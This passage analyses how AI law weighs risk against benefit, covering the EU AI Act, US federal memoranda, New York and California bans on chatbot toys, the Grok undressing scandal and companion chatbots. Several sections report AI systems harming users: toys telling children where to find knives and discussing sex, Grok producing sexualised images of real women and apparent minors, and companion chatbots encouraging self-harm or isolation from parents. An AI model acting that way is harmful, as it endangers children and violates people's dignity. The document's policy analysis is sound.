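Jones settles such differences by imagining a planner who adds up everyone's utility. The blogger harsimony, in *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* (2024), calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". In practice, a company could take the gamble on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it, many of whom would have accepted much less risk.

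## Does AI law set limits by what a use is worth?

AI law mostly does not set limits by what a use is worth. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the first broad law on AI, sorts uses by how much harm they could do, so makers of software that reads medical scans have far heavier duties than makers of a novelty app. Worth matters mainly in the Act's exceptions, such as those letting police scan faces in public, and perhaps in deciding whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable. In 2024 the United States had a more direct test of worth for its federal agencies' own AI, but weakened it a year later.

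### How the AI Act sorts uses

| Class | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm | Nobody may sell or use the system |
| High-risk | Medical scan readers, exam grading, CV screening, emergency triage | Risk management, testing, documentation and human oversight |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to tell that AI is involved |
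| Minimal | Spam filters, most video games | Almost no duties under the Act |

Separate duties apply to general-purpose models. A system is classed as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside check under EU safety law, as most diagnostic software does. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including education, employment, essential services and policing. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task.

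These classes are not consistently stricter or looser for more valuable uses. Emergency triage is in the same class as software that helps managers decide promotions. Storm forecasting can save many lives, but it is on neither list.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them just before they were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and new bans aimed at undressing apps and AI-generated images of child abuse have applied since 2 December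 2026.

### Should the most useful systems carry the heaviest duties?

Most of the high-risk duties concern evidence and control. A company must test its system, record how it works and make sure that a person can intervene. Making these duties heavier is different from setting a stricter risk limit. Medicines must go through trials that sweets do not, but this doesn't mean regulators consider medicines less valuable. It makes sense to demand more evidence about a scan reader than about an app that writes poems, because a patient may die if the scan reader misses a tumour.

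People also tend to become dependent on useful systems. A patient can't easily refuse the software a hospital uses, and a job applicant can't refuse an employer's screening tool. Classifying uses by harm also spares officials from judging benefits, which the seller knows most about and has a reason to exaggerate. Some harms, such as discrimination in hiring, violate rights, and a benefit to somebody else does not normally excuse that.

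Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) make the main argument on the other side in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*. They point out that the AI systems with the greatest social value may also pose the highest risks, because people use them where the stakes are high. Their examples include better medical triage and less biased decisions about loans, jobs and court cases. If a system would leave people safer than they are now, making it much more expensive to launch could do harm.

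Suppose a company has a system that diagnoses a rare disease and would prevent two deaths a year. Selling it would bring in only £0.5m a year, and complying with the Act would cost £1m a year. At HSE's 2001 figure of about £1m for each death avoided, the system would be worth about £2m a year to society, yet the company would lose money by selling it. If the company didn't sell it, nobody would record the two deaths a year as AI incidents.

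The classes also don't depend on what a system replaces. If doctors miss eight tumours in every 100 and the software misses five, using the software means fewer missed tumours, but the Act still treats the software as a source of risk.

Some harmful products are not classed as high-risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can add uses to Annex III only within its eight existing areas. A novelty app outside those areas stays in a lower class no matter how many people it hurts, unless it meets the conditions for a ban or is covered by a product safety law.

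The cost objection is the strongest of these, but it is at least as good a reason to make compliance cheaper or publicly subsidize it as to let useful systems be more dangerous.

### The benefit criterion in Article 7

The European Commission must consider benefit when it changes the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Under *Article 7*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it may add a use only if the risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed. In this comparison, it must consider a range of factors, including the "magnitude and likelihood of benefit" to individuals, groups or society.

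The benefit criterion is out of place here, because the Act defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and a benefit changes neither. A very useful system would probably have to be somewhat more dangerous than a useless one before the Commission listed it as high-risk. But the benefit would affect only whether the high-risk duties applied, not how much risk the system was allowed to pose.

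The European Commission does not seem to have used Article 7's benefit criterion so far. For its first review of the lists, it consulted member states, received 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and reviewed 3,791 reported AI incidents. The resulting *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes the test for adding a use as one of comparable harm. It names several of the Article 7 factors but leaves out benefit, and does not weigh it in any of the cases discussed.

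One government, for example, asked whether therapy chatbots sold as wellbeing tools should count as high-risk. The Commission considered the possible harm to users' mental health and the other laws that might apply, and decided to keep monitoring the chatbots. It did not ask how much they help people who can't get an appointment with a therapist. It also declined to list cameras that detect traffic offences, reasoning that the penalties are less intrusive than those for crimes. It did not mention that such cameras may save lives. The review did not change Annex III, so it is hard to tell what the Commission would do with a system that is both very useful and very risky.

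### When police may scan faces in public

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using it in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
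- locating or identifying suspects in certain serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

This is the Act's clearest example of a rule that depends on the use. It permits the same camera, with the same error rate, in a search for a kidnapped child but not in a search for a shoplifter.

The police must also weigh each use. Under the 2024 wording, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*, they have to consider the seriousness, probability and scale of both the harm that would follow if they did not use the system and the consequences of using it for everyone's rights. The harm avoided is the system's benefit, so the police have to measure benefit and risk in the same terms.

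A judge or an independent authority must authorise each police use in advance, and must be satisfied that it is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency the police may start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. A country that wants to allow such uses must first pass its own law, which may be stricter than the Act.

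This ban in Article 5 covers only law enforcement, so it does not rank uses in general by their worth. A theme park that scans visitors' faces to sell them photographs does less good than a police force looking for a murderer, but the ban does not cover the theme park, which falls under data protection law instead. The legislators seem to have considered the power of the state at least as much as the value of each use.

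Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, compare the police exceptions to the top region of the ALARP framework, where only extraordinary circumstances can justify a risk. The comparison works fairly well, since HSE lets a rescue crew enter that region briefly to save lives. But the rescuers take the risk themselves, whereas the police mostly scan the faces of passers-by who gain little from the search.

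Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission interprets safety as the protection of life and health, so an employer could not use the exception to catch staff who steal. Systems that avoid a ban through an exception usually still count as high-risk, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A medical purpose can therefore make a system lawful without reducing its maker's duties.

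Urgent needs can also speed up a system's approval. Article 46 lets a national authority allow a high-risk system into use before it has finished its conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements. The reasons must be exceptional, such as public security or the protection of life, health or the environment. After an earthquake, for example, a region might start using a new ambulance dispatch system months early. But the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the emergency does not raise the permitted risk.

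### How courts match intrusions to aims

The facial recognition rules follow an approach that European courts had already developed for police surveillance. Under the proportionality test, only a serious aim can justify a serious intrusion on people's rights.

In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police were investigating the robbery of a wallet and a mobile phone. They asked phone companies for the names of anyone who had put a new SIM card in the stolen phone during a 12-day period. An investigating judge refused, partly because the crime was not serious enough under Spanish law. The EU Court of Justice held that only the fight against serious crime could justify a serious intrusion into private life. But the names alone revealed little about anyone's private life, so this intrusion was not serious and fighting ordinary crime could justify it.

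The Court set a stricter test in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) for making phone companies keep everyone's traffic and location data. A government may require this only for a limited period, and only against a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The AI Act uses very similar words about terrorist attacks.

Together these judgments create a stepped limit of the kind a safety regulator might use, permitting more intrusion for more important aims. The Court only had to rank a few aims, not score their benefits on a numerical scale. Most people would agree that preventing terrorism matters more than recovering a phone, but ranking a companion app against a language tutor would be much harder.

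The English Court of Appeal considered live facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The case predates the AI Act, and the court decided it under human rights law that is separate from EU law. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had probably passed police cameras twice, once in a Cardiff shopping street and once outside a defence exhibition. The system almost immediately deleted the data of people who did not match the watchlist.

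The court found that using the system on those two occasions was proportionate, because the effect on Bridges was negligible and the police had a legitimate reason to look for the people on their lists. His lawyers argued that the judges should also count everyone else whose face the police had scanned, perhaps about 500,000 people in 2017 and 2018. The court replied that a very slight impact does not become weightier just because it affects many people.

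A safety regulator could not reason this way about deaths, because a risk that is tiny for each person can still kill many people in a large population. The court's view is more plausible for a brief scan that harms nobody, but mass surveillance may change how a whole society behaves even when each scan is trivial.

Bridges still won his case. The rules gave individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and a worthwhile aim did not make up for the lack of clear limits set in advance. The force had also failed to assess the effects on privacy properly, or to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

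### Who judges that a risk is acceptable?

Article 9 is the part of the EU AI Act that comes closest to setting a risk limit for high-risk systems. A provider, usually the company that develops the system, must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and take measures against them. The risk left over from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, gives no numerical limit, does not specify who judges and does not mention benefit. In practice the provider judges first, and for most of the uses in Annex III it also certifies its own system.

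The Commission's original proposal of 2021 was stricter. Providers would have had to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. As Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain, the phrase came from EU medical device law, which defines it as reducing risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. For example, turning down the power on a surgical tool that cuts with an electric current would prevent some burns, but below a certain level the tool would stop working, so medical device law doesn't require manufacturers to turn it down that far. The Commission's AI proposal used the phrase without this definition.

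The phrase "as far as possible" had already caused trouble for makers of medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated it as nearly equivalent to ALARP, and the standard's European version then ruled out economic considerations. Certification bodies complained that nobody could tell when a manufacturer had done enough. Some consultants advised companies to put their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that a rule with this effect is a poor way to make AI trustworthy.

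They preferred a standard of reasonableness like the one in negligence law. A provider would consider how likely and serious the harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how much the precaution would reduce the system's usefulness. As an example, they point out that a 5 km/h speed limit would save more lives than current limits do.

Considering benefit could also make the standard stricter. A provider might make a system, such as a novelty app, as safe as is feasible and still leave a risk too high for the benefit it offers. A rule that only required reducing risk "as far as possible" would allow that system.

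The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both proposed amendments in this direction. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe these proposals, and comparing them with the final Article 9 shows what was kept.

| Proposed change | In the final text? |
|---|---|
| Identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks | Yes |
| Cover only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce | Yes |
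| Take "appropriate and targeted" measures | Yes |
| Reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" | Yes |
| Remaining risk must be "reasonably judged" acceptable | Only without the word "reasonably" |
| Involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant | No |
| Weigh measures against the system's benefits and goals | No |

Legislators therefore could have adopted the explicit reference to benefit but did not. That counts against reading one into the word "acceptable", though negotiators drop wording for many reasons and may have thought this reference unnecessary. Legal scholars disagree about whether Article 9 allows risks to be weighed against benefits.

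The final wording of Article 9 of the EU AI Act leaves unclear whether a provider may refuse a safeguard because of its cost. Under the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a maker may refuse a safeguard that costs grossly more than the harm it would prevent. Article 9 requires risk reduction "in as far as technically feasible", which, read alone, would oblige the provider to install any feasible safeguard, however expensive. But the article also covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, and calls for an "appropriate balance" among measures. A provider could use either phrase to argue that cost matters.

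Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. Taken literally, it would exclude any danger that can't be reduced in this way, and nobody would have to judge whether that danger was acceptable. Legislators can hardly have intended this.

A provider also can't use technical feasibility to decide how far to reduce a risk. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chest scans show cancer. The provider can set its software to miss ten of the cancers and raise 500 false alarms, or to miss five and raise 2,000. It could also have the software flag every scan, which would miss no cancers and raise 9,900 false alarms. All three settings are technically feasible. Because false alarms lead to needless biopsies, the provider can compare one risk with another without mentioning benefit. But software that flags every scan also saves doctors no time, and the provider needs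 some idea of what the system is for to see that as a loss.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test their systems against preset thresholds that are "appropriate to the intended purpose". A provider could reasonably accept a different error rate for cancer screening than for grading essays. The difference might reflect the value of the purpose or only the harm an error would do, and the Act doesn't specify which.

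Medical AI will eventually have to satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act. Medical device law explicitly provides for comparing risks with benefits to the patient, but the AI Act doesn't, even for software that finds cancer. Providers may combine the two risk management processes, so a manufacturer will probably rely on its medical assessment to show that a risk is also acceptable under Article 9 of the AI Act. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* describes a relief mechanism in the 2026 amendments for sectors with their own laws.

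### Is ALARP hidden in the Act?

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that the Act works much like the British tolerability framework. On his reading, the prohibited class corresponds to HSE's unacceptable region, the high-risk class to the tolerable region and the minimal class to the broadly acceptable one. He interprets Article 9 as requiring providers to keep reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. In his view, society then tolerates the remaining risk because the system is useful.

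This would make Article 9 easier to apply. But although HSE's three regions look similar to the Act's classes, they depend on the size of the risk, whereas the Act's classes depend mainly on the field of use. The Act treats a CV screener as high-risk even if no one can show that it has harmed an applicant. Article 9 also doesn't mention gross disproportion, and its phrase "technically feasible" is closer to the strict wording the Commission preferred for medical devices.

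The Commission has even challenged the British test in court, arguing that the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" in Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act fell short of an EU directive on workplace safety. The Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 because the Commission had not identified clearly enough the legal standard it accused Britain of failing to meet. As Novelli and colleagues note, the Court took no specific position on whether the test was compatible with the directive, so the judgment doesn't show whether EU law accepts ALARP.

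Even if Teichmann is right, the limit would not be use-dependent in the strict sense. As with ALARP in Britain, a use's worth would matter only if a safeguard made the system less useful or the provider had to consider withdrawing it.

Novelli and colleagues criticise the draft Act for classifying systems by broad field without judging proportionality in each case. They would assess each system through realistic scenarios that cover the hazard, the people exposed and how vulnerable they are. A proportionality test would then weigh the values the system promotes and endangers against the burden safeguards place on those values. If the burden was grossly disproportionate, the system would be in the wrong class. This would give useful systems some credit, but a provider could always describe a scenario that suited it, and an authority would need enough staff to check thousands of scenarios.

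A technical standard may make Article 9 more definite. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting one on AI risk management (prEN 18228). Once the Commission has approved such a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The standard could in principle include an acceptable rate of missed cancers for screening software. But the Commission asked for standards that apply to high-risk AI in general, so this one is more likely to describe how to choose a threshold than to set one for each use. Providers would still have to decide what is acceptable, and a court might disagree after an accident.

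### The American test for government AI

The US federal government adopted a much plainer rule for its own agencies. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the White House, issued memorandum M-24-10. It applied to AI that could affect people's rights or safety, with exceptions including national security systems. Before using such a system, an agency had to state the system's purpose and expected benefit, and compare the benefit with the risks. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency was not to use it.

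This test is close to the principle of justification in radiation protection, but the word "meaningfully" makes it slightly stricter, since a bare surplus of benefit would not be enough. A more valuable system could carry more risk and still pass. OMB wanted agencies to support the benefit with measurements where possible, such as lower costs, shorter waiting times or less danger to human life. If an agency couldn't measure the benefit, it had to explain what would improve and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The NRC had made a similar comparison for the tritium marker, pointing out that battery-powered lights could do most of the same jobs.

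The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which aims to speed up the government's use of AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must still test these systems before using them and assess their impact. They must still state the expected benefit, supported by measurements or a written analysis, and consider the likely effects on privacy and civil rights.

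But the new memorandum doesn't repeat the instruction to reject a system whose benefits fail to meaningfully outweigh its risks. It instead requires an official to formally accept the risk. Agencies must still gather much of the same evidence, but the memorandum doesn't state what that evidence must show. An official could still apply the old test, but could also approve a system with large risks and a modest benefit.

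Even the 2024 test had a weakness, because agencies mostly judged their own projects. An agency that has already paid for a system to detect benefit fraud has a reason to overestimate the savings and underestimate how many families will be wrongly accused. Britain's radiation rules deal with this by keeping the minister who decides whether a practice is justified separate from anyone who promotes it. OMB required someone who had not worked on the system to review the agency's assessment, but that reviewer could belong to the same agency.

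## How has the law treated AI toys, companions and undressing apps?

Lawmakers have mostly acted on evidence of harm and given benefit little formal weight. New York and California have imposed multi-year bans on toys with companion chatbots without first assessing what children might gain from them. The European Union has banned apps that undress people in photographs, which have almost no benefit. Companion chatbots are a harder case, because some lonely people value them and some families blame them for a child's death. States have restricted particular features but left the products on sale. Oddly, federal medical law makes it harder to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression than as a friend.

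### Two states ban chatbot toys

On 24 November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans making, distributing or selling chatbot toys in New York. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the law covers talking stuffed animals, robots and dolls marketed to children aged 12 and under, and that sellers who break it can face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. According to *AI chatbot toy ban* (The Dispute Index, 2026), the ban starts on 22 February 2027, too late for the Christmas season, and expires after five years.

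California had acted first. The governor approved its ban on 10 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), which reproduces the law. The ban applies to physical toys for children under 16 and ends on 1 January 2031. Ordinary California laws passed in 2026 take effect at the start of 2027, so the ban will begin about seven weeks before New York's. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 to 1, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author.

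The two states enforce their bans differently. New York's attorney general can seek penalties without proving that a toy injured anyone. California relies on lawsuits by people who have suffered an injury, and they can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A shop that sold a toy with no ill effects might therefore face a large penalty in New York but no lawsuit in California.

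Neither law covers every talking toy. California's applies only if the chatbot gives human-like answers, can meet a child's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes voice-controlled speakers that don't form such relationships, and video game characters that talk only about the game. A toy that drills spelling and stores nothing about the child between sessions could probably stay on sale. The legislators were therefore judging one use of AI in toys, companionship, which they thought was especially dangerous for small children.

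### What the toy tests found

The best-known evidence comes from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that publishes a yearly report on unsafe toys. *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the group's 2025 tests of four chatbot toys. Three ran on some version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use. Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy, performed worst. It told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, explained how to strike a match, and introduced new sexual topics into a conversation that was already explicit.

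PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and helped researchers find dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Alilo sells the bunny for children as young as three. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, and a child may talk to a favourite toy for hours. Two other toys listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, and one photographed a researcher in a mode that was supposed to prevent it.

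Other testers found similar problems. In January 2026 Common Sense Media, which reviews children's media, found that more than a quarter of AI toys' responses were unsuitable for children, according to Carley's *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (2026). The New York State Senate press release *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) describes a test of a robot called Miko. When the tester told it about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from, Miko suggested a tree, a bench, a roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe.

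These tests demonstrate a hazard, but they don't show how likely it is to hurt a child. Adult researchers steered the conversations towards dangerous topics, and a four-year-old is unlikely to ask about sexual practices. The samples were also tiny. Even if PIRG had picked its seven toys at random, two failures out of seven would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. Neither the California analysis nor the New York press release describes a child physically injured by a chatbot toy.

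The most serious cases that legislators cited involved chatbots rather than toys. In a statement supporting his bill, Padilla described the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had formed an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, and warned that companies were now putting the same technology into toys. The comparison is partly fair, because both use the same kind of model. But a teenager typing alone at night for months is in a very different situation from a small child with a talking bear in the living room.

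Gounardes's office also argued that the toys foster emotional dependence and displace play that teaches social skills. For the second point, it cited a survey in which 63% of parents expected chatbot toys to reduce time spent on other kinds of play. The survey measured parents' expectations, not observed changes in play. Developmental harm might be the most serious problem with these toys, and it takes the longest to detect.

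The makers' responses were mixed. FoloToy suspended sales of Kumma after the 2025 tests, and in 2026 the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was carrying out a rigorous review, but PIRG found the next year that whatever Alilo had done wasn't enough. Publicity can therefore get a toy fixed, but that depends on the company, and parents can't tell from the box how a company will respond.

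### Legislators dropped the study of benefits

Manufacturers promote chatbot toys as educational. PIRG, a critic of the toys, accepts that chatbots could give children personalised help with learning, alongside teachers and parents (reported in The National, 2025). A child whose parents work long hours might get more practice in conversation, or in a second language, from a toy than from anyone at home. There is little evidence for or against such benefits from toys in particular.

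The original text of New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) required four state officials to report within four years on the potential "risks and benefits" of chatbot toys. Educational value was first on the list of topics, which also included emotional dependence, the effects at different ages, and whether parents actually use parental controls. The ban was to last five years, so the legislature would have had the report for about a year before deciding whether to renew the ban.

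The amended version that the New York State Senate passed doesn't require such a study. Gounardes's press release announcing the vote still described a task force that would study the toys' risks, but it no longer mentioned benefits. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* also described the task force.

The opponents in California also didn't argue that children would lose something valuable, at least in the parts of their letters that the committee quoted. The Civil Justice Association, a business group, complained that the definition of a toy was vague and would invite lawsuits. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew that a toy broke the law. The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, opposes moratoriums and prefers study, according to The Dispute Index.

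Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, made the best case against the California bill. Hinduja (2026) argues in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* that researchers know very little about AI toys and that a ban would help keep it that way until 2031. He cites Kumma as a toy that scrutiny had improved. A ban meant to allow time for gathering evidence should at least not stop people from gathering it.

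This objection is strong against New York's final law, which bans distribution and has no explicit exception for research, so a university that lent toys to families could be breaking it. But the toys are still available in most other states, where researchers can study children and could compare them with children in New York and California. The objection would have been much weaker if New York had kept its study.

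Legislators also have a reasonable defence for acting before the benefits are known. Most children would lose little by waiting five years for a talking bear, because they have dolls, blocks, books and each other, as Gounardes's office pointed out. A five-year delay to a good scan reader would mean missed cancers. When the lost benefit is small and easy to replace, a temporary ban does little harm, and legislators can be fairly sure of this without measuring the benefit. The NRC reasons the same way about tritium markers and battery-powered lights, and Britain is stricter still about toys, forbidding any added radioactivity. On this view, New York and California did judge what AI toys were worth, but they did so implicitly and for the whole class.

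That judgement would be more convincing if the bans removed the danger. Daily Voice reports that a coalition of more than 155 groups and experts found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, many of them promoted for three-year-olds while showing age settings of 16 to 18. The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling the toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to obey applicable laws, and eBay said it continually reviews its policies. If a retailer adopted the coalition's proposal, toymakers could return to the market by passing a test, which neither state allows during its ban.

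### Grok and the undressing bans

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women and girls to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often in reply to the woman's own picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

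The second figure is rougher than the first because the group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, of which only about 100 appeared to show children. The group also did not examine what users had asked for, so some of the images may have shown consenting or invented adults. But even if nine in ten were harmless, Grok would have produced about 300,000 harmful images in less than two weeks.

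X first limited image generation to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this merely turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. In mid-January 2026, X said it would block Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Musk's main defence was freedom of expression. He accused critics of wanting an excuse for censorship, and said that Grok's adult setting should allow partial nudity only for imaginary adults. He did not defend undressing real people, so nobody with a serious stake in the dispute claimed that the use that caused the scandal had any benefit.

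Governments responded in several ways:

- Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January 2026, then restored access within weeks after receiving assurances about safeguards.
- In Britain, Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January. A law against creating intimate images of adults without their consent, or asking someone else to create them, took effect on 6 February. Ministers also promised to make it an offence to supply undressing tools, through the Crime and Policing Bill.
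- The European Commission opened its own investigation of X in January. The EU then added undressing apps to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, and that ban has applied since 2 December 2026.
- In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

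Some American states had acted before the scandal. WSKG (2025) reported that New York lawmakers had made it a crime to use a minor's image or likeness to generate sexual content with AI. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, said at the time that not every company had been diligent about adding guardrails.

### Why undressing apps need no fine balancing

Under ALARP with withdrawal as an option, the harm a product is allowed to do is proportional to its value, so a product worth almost nothing is allowed to do almost no harm. Suppose the legitimate value of an undressing app is £10,000 a year and the disproportion factor is 10. The app would have to be withdrawn if it did more than £1,000 of harm a year. One schoolgirl whose classmates pass round a fake nude of her has almost certainly suffered more than that, so the regulator doesn't need to know how many victims the app has.

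The value of undressing apps is close to zero even though customers pay for them, because they are paying for a picture that the person in it has refused or would refuse. The benefit comes directly from doing the harm, and most ethical and legal traditions don't count a wrongdoer's enjoyment in favour of the wrong, just as a burglar's gain is no reason to tolerate burglary. This argument doesn't assume that sexual entertainment is worthless, a judgement that many people think the state should not make. An image generator that shows invented adults, or adults who have agreed, gives its users much the same pleasure without a victim.

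The proportionality test also supports a ban on undressing apps. Protecting people from sexual humiliation is a legitimate aim, a ban advances it, and milder measures work badly because a victim can't get an image back once strangers have copied it. The burden on legitimate users is small as long as the ban exempts consensual use.

Deciding which products the ban should cover is difficult. An app advertised as a way to undress classmates is easy to include, but Grok, which caused the scandal, was a general image editor that could also restore old photographs. In January 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, warned that the proposed British ban seemed to cover only apps built solely for undressing people, and so would miss tools like Grok.

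Regulators have to weigh benefits against harms again when a ban affects general-purpose tools. A filter strict enough to stop every undressing request will also refuse some swimwear shops that want to show clothes on a model, and some doctors who need pictures for a leaflet on breast surgery. When Indonesia blocked all of Grok, users also lost translation and homework help. The proportionate course is usually to forbid the use and require the provider to take reasonable steps against it, which leaves the regulator to decide how many wrongly refused requests are acceptable to prevent one image. In making that trade-off, the regulator has to consider the legitimate uses a safeguard blocks, but not whether undressing people has any value.

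### Companion chatbots have a benefit to weigh

Companion chatbots simulate a friend, a partner or a confidant, and many young people use AI this way. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, as 404 Media reported in November 2026. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most were not replacing human friends altogether.

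The link with loneliness could exist because companions make people lonelier, by taking up time they would have spent with others, or because lonely people are more likely to try companions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites MIT Media Lab research in which about 12% of users had turned to companion chatbots because of loneliness and 14% because of personal or mental health problems. That supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

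*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, found in experiments that talking to a companion chatbot made people feel less lonely immediately afterwards, about as much as talking to another person did. A longer experiment by Fang and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so this is only a correlation. Both results could be true, because a chatbot could comfort someone after each conversation and still leave them worse off over time.

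Some users describe a much larger benefit. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used a companion called Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, volunteered that it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. These sincere reports deserve some weight, but a survey of current users can't include anyone whom the app had driven away or harmed badly.

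The evidence of severe harm consists mainly of individual cases. The California analysis describes three. Sewell Setzer died in 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot that had urged him to come home to it. Adam Raine, aged 16, died in 2025 after long discussions with ChatGPT, which had discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt. The parents of a 17-year-old in Texas said a chatbot had encouraged him to hurt himself and expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Setzer family's lawsuit, so no court decided what had caused Sewell's death.

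A few such cases can't establish how much a chatbot raises the risk of suicide. Character.AI has more than 20 million users, according to the same analysis. At a yearly suicide rate of 10 in 100,000, close to the world average, about 2,000 people in a group of that size would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. But the transcripts do show that the chatbots responded in ways no competent adult would, and a company can fix those responses without knowing how much they raise the risk.

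### States regulate features, not companionship

American states have mostly regulated how AI companions behave. A 2025 California law, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if the users might reasonably think otherwise. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against sexual content and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. New York's companion law of the same year requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, as WSHU (2025) reported.

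Both states went further for children in 2026. California's new laws include limits on the length of chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York's legislature passed a bill requiring age checks and banning features that simulate emotional relationships with minors. In October, Hochul signed a law against chatbot features that foster emotional dependency in children, encourage self-harm or draw them into sexually explicit conversations, Hughes reports.

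The Business Council of New York State did argue from benefit. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the council complained that the bill defined chatbots too broadly and would in effect ban minors from "increasingly essential" tools. That may exaggerate the bill's effect, since a homework helper doesn't need to simulate romance. But a loose definition could deprive children of tutoring as well as false friendship.

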